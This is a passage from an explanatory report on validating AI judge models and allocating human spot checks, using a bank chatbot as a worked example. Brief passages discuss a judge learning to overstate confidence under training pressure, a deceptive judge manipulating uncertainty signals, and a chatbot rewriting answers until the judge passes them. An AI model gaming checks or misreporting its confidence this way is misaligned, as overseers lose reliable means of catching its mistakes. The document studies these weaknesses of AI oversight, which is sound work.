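| None (the original model) | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Maths problems | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Maths and factual questions with checkable answers | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| Both, plus human preferences | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training on maths alone made the judge better at maths-like questions and worse at predicting what people prefer. Adding other checkable questions roughly restored its original accuracy on preferences, but only human preference data raised it above that level. The experiment shows that transfer can fail, but it tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

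A judge can also do well on checkable questions for the wrong reasons. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that simple features of the wording, such as sequences of nouns and verbs, could predict 70% of judges' decisions about maths answers. The judges also tended to favour the work of stronger models even when it was wrong. Because better models usually write differently, a judge like this could pass a maths test by recognising their style, and the bank would then be trusting it for that ability.

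Competence can be just as uneven in models that answer questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 was over 97% accurate at extracting dates, parties and procedural steps from documents, but across the models tested, accuracy on the substance of the legal analysis averaged below 40%. The models were taking the exam rather than grading it, but an examiner who checked only dates would have greatly overestimated their legal analysis.

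### One judge, different questions

Trust may not even carry over between two questions about the same text. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that language models gave for denied requests. If a request was denied for two reasons, an explanation that names only one is useless as advice, even if it is true. The study checked exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. It compared the results with three judges' ratings using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that passes the check above one that fails. A judge that guesses would score 0.5.

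The judges rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the stated reasons were correct. Those ratings separated useful from useless advice with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62, partly because a true reason can still be bad advice. When one of the same judges was asked whether making the changes would get the request allowed, its AUROC was 0.97. According to the study, only the exact check shows which judge is strong enough to ask. The bank could check its judges this way on loan refusals, because it has the rules for those, but it has no exact check for tone.

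Planted errors have a similar limitation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) took worked solutions and either deleted a required step or added a plausible but made-up fact. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of the intact ones. A judge may reasonably pass a solution if the missing step is easy to infer, so the 4.7% isn't clear evidence of bad judgment. But the gap between the two kinds of error does mean that a judge's score depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. If the bank's staff plant misprinted fees, they learn how well the judge catches misprints, but they may learn little about how well it catches subtly misleading advice.

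In other studies, the gap between questions is smaller or goes the other way. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested judges on AI agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. The judges agreed with people on 88–92% of 126 runs. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the agent had finished its task, but did so more often about whether the evidence supported the agent's claims, especially when that evidence was an icon or a layout. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) is a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. A GPT-5.4 judge agreed moderately with people on whether answers were grounded in the source text (a kappa of 0.40) but only slightly on whether they were correct (0.14). The judge had the source text, which was enough to judge grounding. Both results fit the finding in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that judges need the relevant text, so a judge's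 performance on a test that includes the text is a poor guide to its performance on tasks that don't.

### A correction borrowed from another domain

Many judges also output a confidence score, which the bank might use to decide which answers a person should see. The score is useful only if the judge is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Developers can often fix a badly calibrated judge by fitting a simple curve to some labelled examples. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a curve fitted in one domain still works in another.

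They used thirteen judges and eight domains, including school maths, code, summaries and trivia. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct. For every ordered pair of domains, they fitted a correction curve in one and applied it in the other, which gave 1,176 transfers. They compared two kinds of curve: temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number that pulls every probability towards or away from 50%, and Platt scaling, which has two. They counted a transfer as harmful if the corrected probabilities were worse than the originals. The table shows how often this happened in the main set of 448 transfers.

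| Curve | Fitted in another domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Sixteen local labels were safer than a larger set from elsewhere, but the choice of curve mattered as much as where the labels came from. The cruder correction carried over fairly well, and the difference between 13% and 9% is well within the margin of error.

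The judges' stated probabilities were poor. Afrin and Shihab score them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The original judges averaged 0.414, and the best correction in the table lowered that to about 0.243. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from making overconfident judges less confident, which would help in almost any domain.

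Borrowed calibration curves may do more harm to better judges. Among four somewhat larger models, borrowed Platt scaling made calibration worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, started with a score of 0.232, where lower is better. Borrowed Platt curves raised this to about 0.284 on average, while sixteen local labels lowered it to about 0.180. The Sonnet result is only suggestive because it comes from one judge.

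Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without labels from it, unless it makes some assumption about how the domains are related. Suppose the judge gives every answer about tone the same score, whether 25% or 75% of those answers are good. The bank sees the same scores in either case, so any procedure will produce the same probability, which must be wrong by at least 25 points in at least one case. The bank can tell the two cases apart only by labelling some answers about tone.

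The study's samples are small, a limitation noted in the paper. Each domain had 40 items, 24 of them used for testing, and two small models produced the answers. In the domains for summaries and one kind of trivia, the study used overlap with a reference text as a proxy for correctness. Results for individual transfers are therefore very noisy, and the averages cover only eight domains. The proof doesn't depend on these data, but it concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often real domains differ that badly.

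### Close contests

The bank could also lose track of a judge's accuracy without changing the task. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) examined AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a judge model compares each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed reference model's answers. They report that over 90% of recent papers on one family of training methods relied on it alone. Its designers had validated it by showing that it ranks chatbots much as people do on Chatbot Arena.

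Xu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Over all the chatbots, τ was 0.869, so the judge and the people agreed on about 93% of pairs. But these chatbots differ widely in quality, while researchers usually use the test to show that a new training method improved a chatbot's score by about two points. Among pairs less than two points apart, τ was 0.196, or about 60% agreement. τ dropped similarly on other popular tests.

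Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any test does worse on near-ties and the human ranking is also least certain there. Xu and colleagues add that other researchers have questioned the reliability of Chatbot Arena's rankings. Still, a two-point lead on this test is weak evidence that people would prefer the new chatbot, which is not apparent from the overall figure of 0.869. Comparing each chatbot with three reference models instead of one helped on another test, WildBench, where τ for close pairs was 0.455 with three references and zero or less with any single one. But this tripled the number of comparisons, and spreading AlpacaEval's usual number over several reference models did not consistently help.

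### Chatbots built with the judge

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that success itself can make a judge invalid. She writes about search engines and chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, but her argument applies more widely.

Researchers first validate a judge against human labels on existing systems, none of which contain judge models. Encouraged by the result, developers build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data, and people confirm that the systems improve. But the new systems favour whatever the judge rates highly, so its scores for them partly reflect their access to its preferences. Developers may then adopt a worse system because it scores better. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top twenty results of BM25, a standard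 search formula, and then finding that BM25 is perfect.

Suppose the bank's chatbot, which gives good answers 60% of the time, now rewrites each answer until the judge passes it. The judge passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, so if each draft is independent of the last, 54% of drafts are good and pass, and 12% are bad and pass. About 82% of the answers customers receive (54/66) are therefore good, a large improvement on 60%. But the judge now passes every answer, including the roughly 18% that are bad, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old hit rates gives an impossible true rate of 117%. If a rival chatbot that doesn't use the judge gives good answers 85% of the time, the judge passes only 81% of its answers, and the bank picks the worse chatbot if it compares pass rates.

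Dietz adds that a judge can separate systems only along dimensions it knows about, so as systems improve, it gradually loses the ability to rank the best ones. She doubts that ensembles, varied prompts or hidden labels will help for long, since developers can build these into their systems too. In her view, human judgment can't become a reusable component in the same way, though a reward model trained on human preferences is a reusable copy of past human judgment. Developers still can't build in a verdict that people haven't given yet, which supports her remedy of fresh human labels on current systems in every development cycle. She argues from earlier experiments and doesn't measure how quickly a judge's validity decays.

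### What would make transfer credible

One improvement is to test a judge on checkable tasks that get steadily harder and see how its accuracy changes. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) set up such a test using competition maths problems with five levels of difficulty. It gave models answers and worked solutions only for levels 1 to 3, then tested problem-solvers and evaluators on levels 4 and 5. The bank could start with questions about a single fee, then move to accounts with exceptions and comparisons between accounts. A judge whose accuracy barely falls is more likely to be reliable at the next level than one that has only passed the easy questions. But somebody has to decide what counts as harder, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* found that several sensible measures of difficulty disagreed. Judging tone may also be a different kind of task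 from answering fee questions, rather than a harder one.

Some answers that nobody can check today become checkable later. People can compare a judge's ratings of forecasts with what happened, and the bank can record the judge's verdict on advice about disputing a charge and see months later whether the dispute succeeded. These outcomes test the judge on the real task, and it can't have learned them in training because they come after its verdict. But they take time to arrive, and the chatbot may have changed by then. They also cover only customers who followed the advice, and a customer can win a dispute despite bad advice.

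The bank still needs people to judge tone. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises comparing the AI judge's labels with human ones item by item, because a judge can rank systems correctly while being wrong about many individual items. In *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, Dietz suggests that people take the first step and AI then extend their work, so that people don't just rubber-stamp what a model proposes.

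Once the bank has fresh labels on tone, it no longer has to assume that a judge's skill with fees carries over to tone. It only has to assume that this month's labelled answers resemble the month's other answers, which it can ensure by choosing them at random. Tests on checkable tasks are then most useful for rejecting judges that can't follow a fee schedule, so that staff don't spend time labelling answers to test them.

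## How to spend scarce expert judgment

Choosing answers at random keeps the bank's labels representative, but the judge and the staff agree on 82% of answers, so about 246 of 300 random checks only confirm the judge's verdict. The labellers in Jain and colleagues' study needed roughly two and a half minutes per comparison, so 300 checks would take about twelve hours at that pace. Several research groups have tried to make better use of reviewers' time, mostly by using the AI's own confidence to decide which answers people check.

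### What random checks can find

A spot check is a human review of a sample of the answers or verdicts in a running, mostly automated system. Suppose a share p of the answers contains some fault. One randomly chosen answer is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n answers are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one example is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of answers have the fault, 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one example. So if 300 checks find nothing, the bank can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. This confidence doesn't depend on the quality of the judge and hardly depends on the size of the stream, so 300 checks would give nearly the same assurance about ten million answers.

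Serious faults are usually much rarer than 1%. If one answer in 1,000 has the fault, 300 random checks have only a 26% chance of finding an example, and the chance falls to 3% if the fault is in one answer in 10,000. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells one customer a day to stop paying the mortgage. With 300 random checks a day, the bank needs 23 days for a 50% chance of finding one case, and by then 23 customers will have received that advice. These figures assume that staff recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they miss half the cases, 300 checks are only as effective as 150 checks that catch every case.

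The bank can do better if someone knows where such faults are likely. If 400 answers a day concern missed mortgage payments and staff check 100 of those, they have a 25% chance of catching that day's bad advice. But this works only for faults that someone has thought of.

### Checking more where the judge is unsure

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend prediction-powered inference. Instead of choosing items uniformly, they make a person more likely to label an item when the model is less certain about it. Each item contributes

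f + (y − f) × ξ / π

to the estimate, where f is the judge's verdict, y is the human label, π is the chance that a person checks the item, and ξ is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. Dividing by π keeps the average unbiased, because an item with a small chance of selection counts for more when it comes up.

Suppose the bank's judge reports high confidence on 8,000 of the day's answers and gets 10% of them wrong, and reports low confidence on the other 2,000 and gets half of them wrong. That makes 1,800 mistakes, or 18%, as before. The staff check 200 answers from the first group (2.5%) and 100 from the second (5%), so each checked answer represents 40 in the first group and 20 in the second.

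| | Checked | Bad answers the judge passed | Good answers the judge failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 200 | 15 (representing 600) | 5 (representing 200) |
| Low confidence | 100 | 30 (representing 600) | 20 (representing 400) |

The judge is wrong on 70 of the 300 sampled answers, or 23%, but this overstates its error rate because the sample contains extra doubtful cases. Weighting the sample to correct for this gives 1,800 mistakes in 10,000 answers, or 18%. The judge passed 6,600 answers, including 1,200 bad ones, and failed 600 good ones, so the corrected number of good answers is 6,600 − 1,200 + 600 = 6,000, which matches the true rate of 60%.

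Zrnic and Candès prove that the optimal probability of checking an item is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. Here the ideal ratio between the two groups is about 2.2 to 1, close to the bank's split. Targeting lowers the standard error only from about 0.025 to 0.023, so the 300 targeted checks give about the same precision as 346 random ones. The gain would be larger if the judge's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

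In its developers' experiments, active inference needed 20–25% fewer labels than uniform sampling to measure approval of politicians' messaging and to study protein structure, and over 60% fewer to relate income to age in census data. It needed 70–85% fewer labels than methods that use no predictions, but much of that saving comes from having predictions at all. None of the predictors was a language model marking text.

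The method can also backfire. Suppose the bank trusts its judge's confidence too much and checks only 20 of the 8,000 confident answers and 280 of the others. Each check in the confident group now represents 400 answers, so one mistake there moves the estimate by four points. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error more than doubles, and the 300 checks give only as much precision as about 55 random ones. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing in some uniform sampling.

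*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that a language model's confidence can be a poor guide to which items people should label. When GPT-4o's stated confidence was used to choose which texts people should label for political leaning, politeness or misinformation, the resulting confidence intervals were often wide. The paper's method estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves back towards uniform sampling when they are poor. In the paper's experiments, this method was essentially never worse than uniform or ordinary active sampling. However, it depends on a setting for how much error to allow for, and a bad choice can move the sampling too far towards or away from uniform.

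Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply the idea to judge models whose verdicts arrive in a stream. They give every item a fixed minimum chance of an audit and raise the chance above that minimum where the labels so far suggest that people's verdicts are hard to predict. Their confidence intervals are valid at every moment, so an auditor can watch the estimate and stop when it is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee under that kind of stopping. To reach an interval of width 0.10 on Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels, against about 1,100 for the strongest competing method. The guarantee holds even if the judges are biased or make the same errors, because it comes from the known chances of audit. But it assumes that the items keep coming from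 the same distribution, which the bank can't count on when its customers change.

A simpler design sorts answers into groups by confidence, samples at random within each group and weights each group by its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested it by estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 200 labels. The typical error was 2.46 points when labels were allocated in proportion to group size, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number. The usual formula gives about 2.8 points for plain random sampling, so equal allocation did worse than ignoring confidence. The paper also compared having people mark answers directly with having them calibrate an AI judge. On MMLU-Pro, using the judge required fewer human labels in only six of 56 pairings of model and judge, even under idealised assumptions.

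### Letting the judge decide only the clear cases

An accurate average doesn't help the customer who got a wrong answer. *AURA* (2026) uses human checks to correct individual verdicts. In most of its tests, with people verifying about 3% of the data, it matched or beat baselines that used far more human labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, chosen so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate.

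The bank could set such a threshold with its 300 labelled answers. Suppose it wants the judge to agree with its staff at least 90% of the time. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, each time counting how often the staff disagree with the verdicts above it. The observed rate of disagreement may be low by chance, so the bank uses an upper limit that the true rate exceeds only 10% of the time. At a threshold of 0.8, the judge decides 180 of the 300 answers and the staff disagree on 12, or 6.7%. The upper limit is about 9.7%, so this threshold is acceptable. At 0.7, the judge decides 220 and the staff disagree on 20, or 9.1%. The upper limit is about 12%, which is more than the 10% allowed, so the bank stops at 0.8.

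Jung and colleagues tried this on conversations from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement. GPT-4 alone reached about 78%. Their system started with a small, cheap model and passed a case to a stronger one whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, with GPT-4 last. With 500 human labels to set the thresholds, the system gave a verdict on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 with a threshold that didn't allow for chance met it in only 54%. In another test, with a target of 80%, the system cost 78.5% less to run than GPT-4 alone.

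Most of these savings are in computing. The system gives no verdict on the remaining 37% of cases, so somebody has to decide them or leave them undecided. The bank's judge would give no verdict on 40%, or 4,000 answers a day. Reviewing those at two and a half minutes each would take more than 160 hours a day.

The guarantee holds even when the judge's confidence scores are poor, but the judge can then settle fewer cases. On one benchmark, GPT-4's stated confidence was higher for a verdict people shared than for one they rejected only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Jung and colleagues raised this to 72% by showing the model examples of several people's choices, one person at a time, and averaging its predictions.

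The guaranteed rate is also an average, so the system can fall short of it on one kind of question. The guarantee also requires the labelled cases to resemble the new ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots and tested on others, the system still met its target over 90% of the time, but the questions in both sets came from the same site.

### Ignorance and disagreement

People can't settle some of the cases that a judge leaves unsettled. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each case, an average of 90% of people agreed with the majority on cases the system had decided, and 82% on cases it had left open. Experts who are sent the open cases will therefore spend some of their time on questions where more labels won't produce agreement.

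In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tries to separate a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among experts. The judge predicts how a group of people would divide over an item, and a regression on labels already collected estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. On one dataset, a prediction was worth about five labels.

Suppose the judge predicts that people would split evenly over whether each of two answers is curt, and its prediction counts as much as five human labels. Nobody has labelled the first answer, so it has the equivalent of 2.5 labels each way. Ten employees have split five to five on the second, which brings it to 7.5 each way. Both estimates start at 50%, but one more "curt" label would raise the first to 58% (3.5 out of 6) and the second only to 53% (8.5 out of 16). An expert's time is better spent on the first answer.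 The second needs a decision about the bank's policy on tone.

Lail tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences. Each pair had labels from 100 people, of which the method saw at most ten. When a tenth of the items went to experts, choosing them by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by estimated ignorance, but the bank can't use that rule because most of its answers have no labels. For those answers, the method would have to rely on signs that an item is unfamiliar to the judge, such as its distance from the items people have labelled. Lail found no public data that could test this properly.

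A separate experiment suggests that the bank shouldn't ask the judge how sure it is. Lail gave a recent OpenAI model descriptions of weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict the rolls. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it gave only a weak hint, although the predictions were just as bad. Lail also acknowledges that the method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals the method relies on.

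### Moving experts upstream

Experts can also do their work before the AI grades anything. Dietz's prototype in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does this with "nuggets", small pieces of information that a good answer must contain, should contain or should avoid, which the AI judge then looks for.

The expert first reads anonymised answers in random order, highlights what matters and adds notes. A language model then turns a note into a clearly worded question, or nugget, which the expert can edit. Before accepting a nugget, the expert sees which existing answers it would match and can catch wording that is too narrow or too broad. Reading the answers first keeps experts from simply approving the AI's proposals, and writing nuggets spares them from giving a long answer a single score, which they tend to do inconsistently. The prototype makes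 the reasons for a score easy to inspect, but the paper reports no user study, so it doesn't establish that experts produce better evaluations this way or spend less time on them.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) offer more evidence in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Their organisation, Forum AI, spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners in several fields and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then used the standards to label examples, and the developers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those labels. Forum AI first applied the method to AI answers about the news. The table shows how well two experts agreed with each other on new examples, and how well the judge matched the final expert label. Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, much as kappa does, while F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are right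 with the share of true cases it finds. Both have a maximum of 1, but they aren't directly comparable.

| Question | Examples | Two experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | About 150 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | About 150 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | About 160 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does a non-neutral answer lean? | About 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

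The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of the study's minimum of 0.67. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that another panel might have set different standards.

Forum AI then asked two AI coding agents to build a judge of source quality from a short task description. The expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 at identifying bad sources, and the agents' judges had 0.03 and 0.30. The comparison favours the expert-guided judge because the experts' own categories defined a bad source and the agents saw no expert labels. The agents didn't arrive at the experts' standard on their own, but the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the written standards and how much from tuning on labels. Forum AI also tested its own method, a conflict of interest that its paper criticises in AI companies.

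Several hundred hours of expert time equals a few weeks of the bank's daily spot checks. That could be time well spent if the standards last, since the judge can apply them to any number of answers. The standards will need more expert time whenever customers start asking about something new.

### Why some checks must stay random

The designs differ most in what they do with an answer that the judge gets wrong while reporting high confidence.

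| Design | What brings an answer to a person | What happens to a confident mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Random spot checks | Chance | It is as likely to come up as any other answer |
| Active inference | The model's uncertainty, plus a random minimum | It comes up rarely, but then counts for more |
| Confidence threshold | Low confidence | It stands |
| Ranking by ignorance | Few labels, or signs that the judge is on unfamiliar ground | It stands, unless one of those signs appears |
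| Expert-written criteria | Nothing, since the experts have already done their work | It stands, unless someone checks the matching |

The three designs in the middle rows depend, to varying degrees, on the AI to indicate where it may be wrong. In the bank's example, the judge makes 800 of its 1,800 mistakes when its confidence is high. Staff who looked only at low-confidence answers would never see those 800, and nothing in the answers they did see would reveal them. Training could make this worse, because a developer who rewards a judge for settling more cases on its own also rewards it for reporting high confidence.

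Expert-written criteria don't depend on the judge's confidence, but the judge still has to interpret each answer correctly. A judge checking whether an answer "states that the fee is £25" might accept one saying that the fee is no longer £25. The criteria also can't cover a fault that no expert foresaw. Somebody has to read a sample of the answers to discover either problem.

Random checks also make the other designs trustworthy. Active inference is unbiased only because every answer has some chance of review. The threshold method's guarantee comes from labelled cases drawn, regardless of the judge's confidence, from the same stream as the new ones. If the bank stopped drawing random cases, it could still use both methods, but it would no longer know whether they worked.

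The bank could reserve 100 of its 300 daily checks for answers chosen at random after the judge has given its verdicts, and use the other 200 on doubtful answers and dangerous topics. If the 100 random checks find no serious faults, the bank can be 95% confident after one day that the rate of such faults is below about 3%, and after thirty such days that it is below about 0.1%. It would have to start counting again whenever it changed the chatbot.

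## Whether human judgment is sound enough to rest on

Random checks protect the bank from its judge's confident mistakes only if the staff doing the checks mark correctly. Premise 5 assumes that human judgment is sound enough to end the chain. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on how well people mark, and much of it is unfavorable.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it captures the quality they want to measure. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable but not valid. When the bank's staff all marked from the old fee schedule, their marks were also reliable but not valid.

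Published evaluations often don't report how consistent their human reviewers were. Writing in Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long machine-written texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether reviewers agreed with one another, and fewer than a third explained how they had resolved disagreements.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions four assumptions behind the use of judge models: that they can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they let evaluation grow with demand, and that they save money. The first matters most for premise 5. Researchers usually defend it by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human scores. This works only if the human scores are valid, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that they may not be. They cite a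 review of twenty years of human evaluations, which found that researchers often gave annotators vague instructions and defined their criteria loosely or not at all, so annotators interpreted the task in different ways.

Their main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, comparing five summaries at a time, and were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three papers that tested judge models on these ratings, one gave the judge this definition but confused it with "disfluency", a speech problem. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. Some also changed the scale. A judge's scores may still correlate with the human ones despite these differences, but it's hard to know what the correlation measures.

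### What agreement with people means

*The Granularity Gap*, the audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, reports that its judge agreed with the consensus of its human raters at a kappa of 0.78. The raters agreed with one another at only 0.58 on the same yes-or-no question, and at 0.21 when they scored severity from 1 to 5. The 0.58 excludes one pair of raters because one of them gave the same label to all 18 responses they shared, and including that pair lowers it to 0.52. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.71, which its author has withdrawn because the released data don't reproduce it.

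Part of the judge's apparent advantage over people arises because the judge is compared with a majority vote, while people are compared with one another. Suppose four employees, like the independent judges in the jury example, are each right 80% of the time, so any two of them agree on 68% of answers. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with the majority of three of them on about 82% of answers, and the fourth employee agrees with the same majority on about 74%. The judge's advantage over a person is therefore about 8 percentage points, not 14. Calderon and colleagues' test is fairer because it compares the judge and one person with the same group of other people.

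The kappa of 0.78 is also based on little evidence. The raters called only 9 of the 73 responses sycophantic, and the judge caught six of those with no false alarms. If it had missed one more, kappa would have been 0.69. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1. The author was one of the five raters, and three of the others were members of his family.

The human raters and the judge also seem to have understood the question differently. Both scored each response separately for flattery and for compliance with the request. The raters' two scores had a correlation of 0.71, while the judge's scores for the same responses were almost unrelated, at 0.07. On a separate sample, three other judge models also kept the two fairly distinct, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.41. So the human raters treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as nearly the same thing, although a chatbot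 can refuse and flatter in one sentence. *The Granularity Gap* leaves open whether ordinary raters should separate them. If the distinction matters, the human raters did worse than the judge here; otherwise, the rubric was wrong to include it, and the judge's skill at drawing it matters little.

A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means only that the judge matches the majority view of certain people who answered a certain question about certain items. The bank can make the claim useful by reporting how many people marked each answer, how often they agreed, and how well one person's marks match the rest.

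### Mistakes in the answer key

Even experts with plenty of time also make mistakes about questions that have definite answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports much stronger AI results on the new version, so some of the models' earlier failures were probably right answers marked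 wrong because of errors in the answer key.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs, had been through an even more elaborate check. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they failed correct solutions that used a different name.

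The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. The flawed problems it found are about 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit, reports that 15–24% cannot be solved. OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass, which may explain some of the difference.

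In all three cases AI helped to find the errors and people then confirmed them. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the AI's analysis, and found 249 broken. The engineers were harsher than the AI-led review, so the AI's analysis was not what led them to see flaws.

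Errors in the answer key matter more as AI improves. Suppose the bank's staff mislabel 5% of answers, independently of the judge's mistakes. If the judge is wrong on 18% of answers, the staff are at fault in about a fifth of the disagreements. If the judge's error rate falls to 2%, the staff are at fault in almost three quarters, and a bank that treats each disagreement as the judge's mistake will usually be wrong. Something similar may already be happening in image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42–48% of the five best models' errors on ImageNet-Hard, a difficult benchmark, were on images flagged as mislabelled, though some of those flags came from AI judges.

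Checking only the benchmark items that models get wrong misses some errors. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, the developers reviewed every item that at least one of several strong models had answered wrongly, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). They acknowledge that this can't find a faulty item that every model answers "correctly". Such items inflate the models' scores, and the models may have memorised the faulty key. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which mention a detail that the tests required.

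This kind of search therefore tends to find the mistakes that lower AI scores and miss the ones that raise them. The SWE-Bench Pro audit fits this pattern. The two reviews differed most on tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-led review.

A small check of the items that a search for bad labels did not flag shows how much the search missed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of models' answers to find suspicious labels. It found that 81% of the items it flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

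Human auditors don't always agree on what counts as an error. *SALUS* (2026) cites two audits of the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. One found 106 errors (6.9%) and the other found 768 (50.1%). Different methods probably explain some of this, but a sevenfold gap suggests that the auditors also had different standards.

### When the people marking depend on AI

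The bank's labels are a check on its judge only if the staff reach them independently. Suggestion bias, the tendency of reviewers to move towards an AI's proposed answer, undermines this independence. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* reports that Agudo and colleagues tested the usual arrangement in 2024, in which a system shows its assessment and a person confirms or changes it. People mostly agreed with the system, even when it was wrong. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled subjective material with or without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions didn't speed them up, but made them more confident and moved their answers towards the AI's. The same model then scored higher when the researchers tested it against those labels.

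Suppose the bank's staff see the judge's verdict first, and it persuades them in a third of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Disagreement falls from 18% to 12%. The staff now pass 186 of the 300 answers instead of 180, so prediction-powered inference puts the chatbot at 62% instead of 60%. Both the judge and the chatbot look better, though neither has changed, and labelling more answers this way would only make the bank more certain of the wrong figure. If staff mark before seeing the verdict, as some of the expert workflows require, this bias disappears, but they still have to apply a complicated rubric without help.

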